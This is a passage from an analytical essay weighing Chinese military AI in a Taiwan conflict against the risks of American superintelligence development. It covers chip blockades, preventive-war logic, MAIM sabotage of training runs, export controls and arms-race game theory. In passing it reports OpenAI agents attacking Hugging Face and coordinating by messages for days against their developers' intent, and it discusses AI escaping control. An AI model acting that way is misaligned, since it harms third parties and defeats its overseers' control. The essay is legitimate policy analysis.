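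China would lose less because it gets less from TSMC. American export controls bar TSMC from making leading-edge chips for China's largest technology companies (Hart 2026, *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race*). Those companies depend increasingly on SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker one or two generations behind. But some Taiwanese-made chips still reach China. The Trump administration began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 in December 2025, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Others are smuggled in. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over the smuggling of 130 servers containing Nvidia's much stronger B300 chip, and 74 of those servers reached Chinese customers.

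In an invented example, American developers have 100 units of computing power and add 60 a year, all from Taiwan. Chinese developers have 20 and add 10 a year, six of them from Chinese chip factories.

| | Today | Two years later, normal supply | Two years later, blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 220 | 100 |
| China | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| American advantage | 5 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 | About 3 to 1 |

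Both countries end up with less than in peacetime, but China gains relative to the United States. This remains true even if foreign suppliers stop servicing SMIC's machines and its output falls by half, which would leave an American advantage of about 3.8 to 1.

The example is weak evidence about the race to superintelligence, because a company can move its chips from one project to another, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra. In a blockade, laboratories could shift computing power from paying customers to research, and the American government could order them to. A blockade might hardly slow a company that was one year from an AI able to design its own successor, but it would delay a company five years away much more.

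China can also put pressure on the chip industry without sending ships. Sources told Nikkei Asia that Chinese customs were delaying shipments of quartz and germanium materials to Taiwan in August 2026, according to a summary by the Institute for the Study of War. A Taiwanese executive said the island had no other source of quartz pure enough for chipmaking equipment, and equipment makers faced delays of months.

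### Why a declining power might attack

If Chinese leaders became convinced that an American company would build superintelligence within two years, they might expect the United States to gain weapons they could not match and then dictate terms over Taiwan, and perhaps over who governs China. Taiwan's chip factories are the part of the American effort closest to Chinese missiles, and Beijing could learn how much they matter from public statements. At the December ceremony in Phoenix, Hock Tan, the head of the chip designer Broadcom, called working with TSMC the key to success in the race to superintelligence, according to UDN's *台積電鳳凰城P5新廠動土 蘋果、超微、博通大咖齊喊要更多產能*.

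A country fights a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and property, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a rising power can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that this leads to war when the shift in power is large and fast compared with the losses from fighting.

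The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Beijing expects to lose 50 points if the United States gets superintelligence first, and 25 points if it fights a conventional war over Taiwan. It sees an 80% chance that the United States will get superintelligence first, and a 90% chance that a war would prevent that. War would then avert an expected loss of 50 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36 points, which is more than the 25 Beijing would lose by fighting. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

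| Assumption changed | Expected loss a war would avert | Cost of war | Better choice for Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 25 | Attack |
| Only a 20% chance that the Americans get there first | 9 | 25 | Wait |
| Only a 40% chance that a war would stop them | 16 | 25 | Wait |
| A believable American promise cuts the loss to 20 points | 14.4 | 25 | Wait |
| The risk of nuclear war raises the cost to 60 points | 36 | 60 | Wait |

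Any one of these changes would reverse the answer. The 90% chance that an attack stops the American effort is the hardest number to defend, because the Americans would keep their existing chips and a war would give them a strong reason to use those chips for military AI. With the other numbers unchanged, an attack makes sense only if that chance is at least 62.5%.

So far the example leaves out Beijing's wish to have Taiwan for its own sake. If the chance of taking the island were worth 10 points, that alone would not justify a war in which China loses 25. But it would reduce the net loss to 15, and then even a 40% chance of stopping the Americans would be enough to justify war. Fear of superintelligence is therefore more dangerous when added to China's existing reasons for war than it would be by itself.

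The incentive to attack also depends on how quickly Beijing would lose the 50 points. If the loss were spread over ten years, Beijing would lose only about five points a year by waiting, and Washington could offer concessions worth that much, which would harm either side far less than a war. A sudden loss would leave no time to negotiate such concessions.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine any commitment that would still bind the United States after it had won an advantage so large that foreign pressure no longer worked. One possibility he suggests is that American developers could train their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block the building of any AI without that rule. The United States might not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would have to inspect the model to know whether the rule was there.

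The decision whether to attack or wait would depend on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. The newsletter Import AI describes research from RAND, an American policy institute, on whether the race for advanced AI makes war more likely, and sums up the answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI".

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Beijing could also attack the American laboratories more directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's effort to build superintelligence, and that these mutual threats could deter both sides from racing. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

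The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but MAIM is closer to the American and Israeli efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, because the saboteur acts before the rival has finished. The saboteur might first covertly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and bomb them only if milder measures failed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI projects are easy targets for now. The data centres are hard to hide underground because they are so large and hot, most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

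The first difficulty is knowing when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot reliably observe each other's progress. MIRI, a research institute that wants superintelligence development halted, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a model can become much more capable after training ends, in ways its developers fail to predict. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services will spy on AI laboratories anyway, and that threats can persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI considers the argument about threats circular, because a state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat meant to secure them.

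METR's recent work at Anthropic supports the doubters. METR's staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks and were still very unsure of the company's pace, and a foreign spy would usually have less to work with.

Critics also object that nobody knows what should trigger the sabotage. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and MIRI both point out that AI progress comes in small steps, unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable. Claude took over its share of Anthropic's research gradually, and no single day would have justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting the threshold at AI research that runs entirely without people. They also argue that vague threats can work. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks it would answer with force, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

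Hendrycks and Khoja's threshold may come too late. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks fully automated research could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years in most forecasts, and that states could agree on an earlier threshold once they had inspections.

The most serious objection is about escalation. MIRI argues that sabotage would usually only delay a project, because developers can restart a corrupted training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A state that wanted to stop its rival would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which could lead to a general war. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) called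 the threats "unilateral and coercive" and doubted that they would deter anyone, since a state that gave up its project would lose as much as one whose project was sabotaged.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates these dangers, that agreed steps would make early or mistaken attacks less likely, and that the bid for total dominance is the real aggression. They are right that a state might attack even if no one had written a theory about it. But if mild sabotage fails, a state that believes its survival is at stake still has to choose between giving up and escalating.

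Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that this kind of sabotage, or the threat of it, will delay AI development by at least six months. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States gets superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that China then acts, and a 60% chance that Washington backs down. These are personal judgements, and multiplying them treats them as largely independent. He acknowledges that they are linked, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight back.

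Delaney's list of six kinds of attack does not include an attack on Taiwan, which would be a poor form of sabotage. Beijing could not aim it at one dangerous laboratory, because it would also cut off chips for phones and cars, and China's own supply of H200s. Beijing also could not deny responsibility. Delaney sees a stronger connection in the other direction, because Chinese attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish than they do now if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

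Other researchers would prefer to make attacks less tempting. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry harder to disrupt, which would lower the chance that an attack works. That could also make the United States seem more determined to win the race, so it would help most if China received some assurance too.

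### Reasons to doubt that AI would cause a war over Taiwan

China has claimed Taiwan since 1949 and would want it even if TSMC had never existed. The Chinese Communist Party announced its 2027 military goals in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. American intelligence agencies see no current Chinese plan to invade in 2027, despite rapid American progress in AI. AI might still affect the timing of an attack, but China could attack for reasons unrelated to AI.

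China would also gain little from capturing the fabs. They contain thousands of delicate machines, and a missile strike or even a long power cut could ruin months of production. Even if the buildings survived, China would need Dutch and Japanese spare parts, American software and TSMC's engineers to run them, and many of the engineers would try to leave. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most important machines, could disable those machines remotely. These obstacles give China a strong reason not to start a war to seize the fabs, but they would not deter a war meant to deny the fabs to the United States, since destroying them would achieve that just as well.

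Chinese leaders may not think superintelligence is close either. Their delegates showed little concern about runaway AI at the Geneva talks in 2024, and Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China's leaders might not see an American breakthrough coming until it is too late for a preventive war. But beliefs can change quickly, as they did in Beijing and Washington after Mythos appeared.

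Beijing also has good reasons to think it could tolerate an American lead. Chinese laboratories have kept fairly close by distilling American models, and they might steal the next one. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon applies his own theory's cautions to AI. He argues that even a very advanced AI could not guarantee a first strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons. The rival could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its missiles, and the attacker could never test the plan properly. If he is right, China would keep its ability to retaliate, and coming second would be far from a total loss. In another chapter, Karl Mueller warns that a false belief that such a strike would work could still provoke an attack.

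These objections make it unlikely that Beijing would start a war mainly to stop American AI. They are weaker if Beijing is already close to attacking for another reason, such as a formal declaration of independence by Taiwan, and its advisers add that the balance of power will soon get much worse for China.

### Do export controls make an attack more likely?

American limits on chip sales to China affect its decision to attack Taiwan or wait in three ways. They slow Chinese AI, as the Institute for the Study of War says they already have, and so may make the PLA less confident of winning. They also make the United States more likely to reach superintelligence first, with China far behind. Finally, they weaken the protection that Taiwan gets from its chip industry. The industry forms part of a "silicon shield", a phrase quoted by the German broadcaster DW, because an attack would damage everyone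 who needs the chips. China can no longer buy the best ones, so it would lose less if the fabs stopped.

Selling more chips would reverse these effects, but it might not be safer. China would have more to lose from a war and less reason to fear falling behind, but the PLA could get better models for its staff and weapons. Washington could not take the chips back if relations worsened. Sales would also help China build its own dangerous AI.

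The usual historical warning is Japan. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, partly because its navy had fuel for only about two years and would grow weaker every month it waited. China, by contrast, has a reason to wait, because it makes its own chips, though worse ones, and expects to make better ones every year.

China's behaviour since the controls began in 2022 fits the second description. It has invested in SMIC and Huawei, bought what Washington allows, and restricted exports of its own minerals. Four years without a war is weak evidence, because the controls would matter most if American AI pulled far ahead, which has not happened yet. The controls probably give China slightly more motive for a preventive attack and less ability to carry one out. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether Chinese leaders come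 to believe in superintelligence before their own chip industry catches up.

The Arizona fabs create a similar timing problem. Once the United States can make and package enough AI chips at home, an attack on Taiwan would do much less to slow American AI laboratories. Beijing can follow the construction schedule, and if it wanted to slow American AI by attacking Taiwan, it would have to act before the end of the decade. After that, it would have less reason to attack Taiwan over AI, but Washington would also have less reason to defend the island.

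## Which danger is greater, and how each affects the other

Both dangers grow when software works faster than the people meant to check it. Before the strike on the school in Minab, American staff had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for about five days when Hugging Face shut them out. Competition makes this worse, because officers fear that the enemy will fire first and companies fear that a rival will release its model first.

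Chinese targeting software harms Taiwan only if China uses force, although the software might influence that decision. A laboratory developing superintelligence, by contrast, can have an accident without anyone intending harm. Planning software, drones and hacking agents already exist, while the evidence about superintelligence comes from weaker systems and forecasts.

Both dangers involve what AI researchers call alignment, or whether a system does what its developers intend. The Pentagon has put speed ahead of it. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

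| | Chinese military AI over Taiwan | American superintelligence development |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Faster targeting, cheap drones, hacking and propaganda; overconfident or hurried leaders | AI that escapes control, an owner who seizes power, or misuse by outsiders |
| Strength of evidence | Good for hacking and propaganda, moderate for drones and planning software, weak for their effect on a war | Good for small failures and faster research, weak for superintelligence itself |
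| Timing | Any crisis from now on, though American agencies see no plan to invade in 2027 | One or two years according to some insiders, decades according to many experts |
| Scale of harm | Part of the cost of a regional war, or of a nuclear one | From a few hacked companies to everyone alive |
| Reversibility | Economies recover, but the dead do not, and Taiwan might never regain its self-government | The worst outcomes would be permanent |
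| Who could prevent it | Mainly China's leaders; Taiwan and the United States can deter them | A few companies and the US government; a lasting halt would also need China |

### Counting only the harm that AI adds

A war over Taiwan would be terrible even without AI, so the harm due to Chinese military AI is only the difference it makes to the war's likelihood, outcome or violence. Similarly, American laboratories are responsible only for the risk they add, because someone else might build superintelligence later if they stopped.

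Bloomberg Economics estimated in February 2026 that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world output, in its first year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, South Korea's by 23%, China's by 11% and America's by 6.6%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. A blockade would cost about half as much as a war, judging by older Bloomberg figures in MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024).

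All the probabilities in this example are invented. Without AI in the Chinese military, the chance of a war over the next ten years is 10%. AI raises it to 12%, because Xi is more confident of winning, and makes any war 10% more costly. The expected loss without AI is 10% of $10.6 trillion, or $1.06 trillion. With AI, it is 12% of $11.66 trillion, or $1.40 trillion, so AI adds $0.34 trillion. Attributing the full $1.40 trillion to AI would exaggerate its effect about fourfold.

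The last column of the table shows how much the American laboratories would have to raise the chance of an irreversible catastrophe for the two dangers to be equal. The figures are based on an assumed cost of at least 30 years of world output, or about $3,300 trillion, for such a catastrophe.

| What Chinese military AI changes | Expected harm it adds | Added chance of catastrophe at which the dangers are equal |
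|---|---|---|
| A war costs 10% more but is no more likely | $0.11 trillion | 0.003% |
| The chance of war also rises from 10% to 12% | $0.34 trillion | 0.01% |
| The share of wars that become all-out nuclear wars also rises from 1% to 1.5%, at a cost of ten years of world output | $1.2 trillion | 0.04% |
| The same, but a nuclear war costs 30 years of output | $3.0 trillion | 0.09% |

In the last two rows, most of the harm comes from nuclear war. A fair comparison has to include nuclear war, because otherwise it would count the worst case for only one of the two dangers. Even with nuclear war included, the American laboratories are the greater danger if they add more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

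Many AI researchers believe the risk is higher than that. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of them in 2023, the median answer to one question was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That answer covers AI from every country and has no ten-year limit. But if American companies accounted for only a tenth of that risk this decade, the resulting 0.5% would still be more than five times the highest threshold in the table.

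However, the researchers have no past cases to help them judge whether 5% is reasonable, and being good at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. Anyone who puts the added risk below one in 100,000 can rank Chinese military AI as the greater danger without contradiction.

The calculation also counts lost output but not lives. A family in Taipei could reasonably worry more about a war that might kill them within a few years. More accurate Chinese targeting might spare some civilians, which would make the first row smaller or negative.

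### Staying ahead of China

The best-known argument for an American lead comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his June 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Later that year, the commission that advises Congress on China made its top recommendation a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. President Trump has since said in a speech, quoted in *Please don't win the AI race*, that "America is going to win" the AI race.

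Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI could replace many of the people dictators have always needed to carry out surveillance and repression. It adds that if a Chinese company had built a model as good at hacking as Mythos before an American one did, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and thinks these could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that companies neglect safety when a rival is close behind, so a large lead would make caution easier.

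China's surveillance in Xinjiang and its steady pressure on Taiwan make the fear of coercion reasonable. But the policies Anthropic recommends would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to matter more than factories, energy and alliances, Americans might not be able to control it either. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, but nobody had a clear answer (Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

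Qian argues that Americans keep finding reasons to think China is about to catch up, even though Chinese models have consistently lagged on general tests over the past year. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If Americans never consider their lead large enough, they will keep putting off caution.

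*America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, a spring 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, put the lead at two to three months, while Anthropic said it was at least several months. At the lower estimate, one 90-day wait of the kind Amodei has proposed would use up the entire lead.

Supporters of an American lead can answer that not knowing its size is a poor reason to give it up. Bauschard himself accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Supporters could also answer Qian by saying in advance how large a lead they would need before slowing down. Anthropic has a target lead of 12 to 24 months but has not promised to slow down on reaching it.

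### The case against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that, if so, racing to build it would be self-defeating for three reasons.

China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival and might attack it. Secrecy would not solve this, because if Chinese spies could steal the research, the American lead would disappear, and if they could not, China would have more reason to attack.

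The developers would also probably lose control of the system. Rivals could match a gradual improvement, so only a sudden leap in ability would give one country a decisive advantage. Such a leap would leave the developers very little time to learn how to control the system.

Finally, an AI able to overpower foreign armies would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over other Americans, including Congress and the courts, so the United States might lose its democracy by building an AI meant to defend it.

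Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back too is greater than one in nine.

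The conclusion depends heavily on assigning only 2 points to being the only country to build superintelligence. If that were worth 9 points, a country would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival was holding back to justify doing the same. If it were worth more than 10, the country would do better to race however much it trusted its rival. Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a high number, while Katzke and Futerman choose a low one because they expect even the winner to suffer.

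*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a gloomier model, in which the United States and China would together gain most from cooperating, but each does better for itself by sabotaging the other. The chance of new "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its developers intend. In both papers, then, the prospects for an agreement depend on how much leaders fear the technology itself.

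Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold the most pessimistic view of superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers train today's AI but cannot choose the aims it ends up with, and that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would use up what people need to live, whichever country built it. They want an international ban, backed by military force if necessary. The attack on Hugging Face supports their claim about training, because training had produced behaviour that OpenAI did not want. It is much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone, which they consider nearly certain.

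Opponents of an agreement doubt that anyone could verify compliance. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. But according to Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security notes that the chips, data centres, software and skilled staff are mostly civilian or dual-use. Without checks, a country that kept to the agreement could fall behind one that cheated.

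Stokes is probably right that inspectors could not easily tell what a data centre is for. But the largest data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors could count the chips in them. That would make a limit on computing power easier to check than a limit on intelligence, but developers would need fewer chips each year to reach the same capability as their methods improved.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is also weaker if progress is gradual. Neither country would then gain a decisive advantage, so each would have less reason to attack the other. But the United States would also have less reason to race.

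### Are both fears inflated?

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to be useful in war but thinks people exaggerate how useful. An intelligent enemy avoids being predictable, so even a perfect planner would often lose. Germany conquered France in 1940 partly by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, but the Allies could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood sooner. An AI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

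Weisiger, a political scientist, also doubts that speed would settle a war. Armies soon find defences against a new weapon, as they have against drones in Ukraine, and a force that loses its machines must wait for factories to replace them. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a great power's most important interests. Military power also has political limits. The United States had plenty of it in Afghanistan but could not impose the government it wanted.

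Other sceptics look at who benefits from the fear of China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American worries about losing the AI race began in 2017, when China announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used the race to argue against regulation. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes further and calls the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". That is too strong, because the PLA's purchasing notices and drone swarms exist regardless of how American executives use them.

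Weisiger's argument is also limited, because it concerns AI that a government uses as a weapon and has little bearing on AI that its owner cannot control. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face without being especially clever strategists. Weisiger also accepts that military AI could cause instability if leaders believed exaggerated claims about it, and some leaders may believe them.

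A sceptic can reply that this is a good reason to stop exaggerating. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase Katzke and Futerman quote as a reason for China and Russia to worry. If such claims are wrong, they alarm Beijing needlessly. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal is more cautious than either camp. He thinks superintelligence would transform the whole strategic landscape but stresses that it is "not a given".

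### Starting with the danger that is easier to see

*Red Lines*, a CNAS report by Daniel Remler, comes close to arguing that present military dangers should have priority. Remler judges the systems of seven Chinese developers by what they can do, whether or not they trail American ones. He finds that these systems can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks, and that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American agents to follow malicious instructions. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Stokes and Remler also want Washington and Beijing to agree on ways to prevent accidents with military AI.

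The practical case for this priority is good. Governments already know several things that would help, such as giving officers more time to check targets, buying more interceptors and testing hotlines. These would be worthwhile even if nobody ever built superintelligence. People trying to prevent a catastrophe caused by a system that does not exist have much more trouble finding out whether their work helps.

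The size of a danger doesn't depend on how well we can document it. The best evidence that a very capable AI is out of control might come too late to act on. If governments always dealt with the best-documented danger first, they would never prepare for one that can happen only once.

Defenders of the priority can reply that almost any imagined disaster would outrank a real one if the imagined harm were large enough. Governments need some evidence of a danger before they spend money on it. The Hugging Face attack provides that evidence for loss of control, though nothing observed so far comes close to extinction.

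Efforts to reduce the two dangers also compete less than the argument suggests. Taiwan's drone budget does not reduce the number of safety researchers at OpenAI. These efforts compete mostly for the attention of a few leaders, for example over the agenda of a summit between Trump and Xi. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* includes conflicting views on whether the greatest risks come from the uncertain period before AGI or from the race itself. If they come from the period before AGI, better rules for military AI would also help countries get through the race safely.

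### What China is racing for

If China is not trying to build superintelligence, the United States has less reason to race and a better chance of reaching an agreement. Chinese policy is mainly about practical uses. The government's 2017 AI plan mentions AGI only once, according to a newsletter by the China analyst Kyle Chan, reproduced on Personal Learnings. Xi has said little about AGI recently and wants the industry to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to OODA Loop's *China has a different vision for AI. It might be smarter*. Zhang Yaqin, a former head of Baidu now at Tsinghua University, says in The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* that American firms "focus on the model" while Chinese ones emphasise its use.

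Chinese companies are strong in machines that use AI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan describes robotaxi companies expanding abroad, delivery drones becoming common in Shenzhen and Shanghai, and firms racing to make thousands of humanoid robots. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of a shared race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu have also argued that AGI is distracting American firms while China concentrates on near-term uses. Schmidt had earlier helped write the proposal to deter a race to superintelligence through threats of sabotage.

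The contrast is less clear than it was. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Stokes concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not its "North Star", and might never be. Il Quotidiano del Sud's account of his report adds that China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to AGI, and that some Chinese companies name it as a long-term goal. Robotics research might also help China build "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change and could be another route to general intelligence.

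China's choices may also reflect a shortage of chips. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei's total chip production will provide 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. A government that cannot keep up in the largest training runs has good reason to say it prefers practical uses. We do not know whether Beijing would make the same choices with ten times as many chips.

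This evidence suggests that the Chinese state is mainly pursuing applications of AI, while some Chinese companies pursue AGI. That should reassure Americans who fear that China will build superintelligence first, but it shouldn't reassure Taiwan, because drones, target recognition and planning software are also applications of AI.

### How Chinese commentators see American AI

Chinese commentators often describe American AI as a means of domination. At a conference in Malaysia in 2026, Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He said that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that open-source models could help prevent it. Gao does not speak for the government, and the PLA is also militarising AI. But he fears American dominance in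 AI much as Aschenbrenner fears Chinese dominance.

The Chinese government usually sounds milder. According to DW, Beijing published a plan for a "diverse, open, and innovative" AI ecosystem around the time Washington was urging other countries to join "America's AI alliance". The plan is partly a bid for foreign support, since China benefits when other countries build on its models.

Mythos made the American lead seem more threatening. To argue for extending that lead, Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun". A Chinese official could just as easily use the remark to argue that China must catch up.

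### From a better model to a better army

A lead in frontier models would affect a war over Taiwan only if soldiers could use the models in time. Anthropic says a government could take "weeks, not years" to field new abilities in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms. That is believable for finding software flaws, because a hacker needs little more than the model and a network connection. Autonomous targeting and swarms also require weapons, tests and trained crews.

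The American military has adopted AI at uneven speeds. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform grew from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Much of this use is ordinary office work. In an AI strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) called for first demonstrations of its leading projects within six months, but regular use takes longer. Project Maven took about nine years from its start to its use in the mass strikes on Iran, but Claude had a role in those strikes a little over a year after it was added to Maven.

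The delay depends on what has to change besides the model. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Military use | What an army needs besides the model | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, translation and propaganda | Little more than computers and a connection | Days to months |
| Planning strikes | Links to sensors and units, and trained staff | Months to a few years |
| Drones that find their own targets | A model small enough to fit on board, the drones, and tests under jamming | One to several years |
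| Detecting submarines | Sensors across the sea and recordings of enemy boats | Years to decades |

OpenAI gives a hypothetical example of the slowest kind of change. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the technology available in 2040 would be far beyond anything navies are planning for. The submarines that carry American nuclear weapons might then be much harder to hide. But this would not help Chinese landing ships cross the strait in 2028.

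The PLA also faces delays. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers. They found that many Chinese decision-makers are beginning to recognise that integrating AI with the rest of the force will be hard and might create weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

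Slow adoption can cancel out a lead in models. Suppose an American company builds a much better model for planning strikes, and a Chinese company matches it six months later. If the American military takes 12 months to put its model into service and the PLA takes four, the PLA will be using its model after ten months, two months before the American military. If the American military takes four months and the PLA takes 12, American officers will have their model 14 months before their Chinese opponents.

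Scharre (2026), who studies military technology, thinks the United States can no longer count on the kind of advantage it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons, because drones and AI are spreading to many countries. This argument is more convincing for small drones and open-weight models than for systems such as Maven, which also depend on satellites, secure networks and years of practice.

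An invasion might succeed or fail within weeks, and a blockade within months. A much better model released after the fighting started could help hackers and perhaps planners, but it would come too late for most other uses. A lead established a year or two earlier could matter more if the armed forces had already adopted the models. For a war in the next two or three years, Taiwan would probably gain more from extra drones and interceptors than from a six-month extension of the American AI lead.

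### How each danger makes the other worse

Fear of China gives American laboratories a reason to hurry and the US government a reason to let them. Hegseth's memo is an extreme example of this reasoning. If it leads companies to spend less time testing their models, the threat from the PLA could make superintelligence more dangerous even without a war.

The American effort probably improves the Chinese models that the PLA asks for, since Chinese developers can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a method called distillation. Fear of an American breakthrough could also give Beijing another reason to attack Taiwan. If a war cut off the supply of new chips, Washington would have a strong reason to put the American laboratories' existing chips to military use with fewer checks.

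Some measures would reduce both dangers. If American laboratories protected their models better, the models would be harder for the PLA to steal and for criminals to misuse. If officers and engineers had the time and authority to stop a system that seemed wrong, armies and companies would make fewer disastrous mistakes.

Other measures involve trade-offs. Chip controls may slow the PLA but can also make China more afraid of falling behind. A slower pace at the American laboratories would allow more time for safety work but reduce their lead. A delay of a few months would probably do Taiwan little harm, because most of what such a lead could add to the island's defence would arrive too late anyway. Hacking is the main exception, so the United States would do well to let Taiwan's defenders use its strongest models to find their own weaknesses, even while it delays using those models to build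 the next ones.
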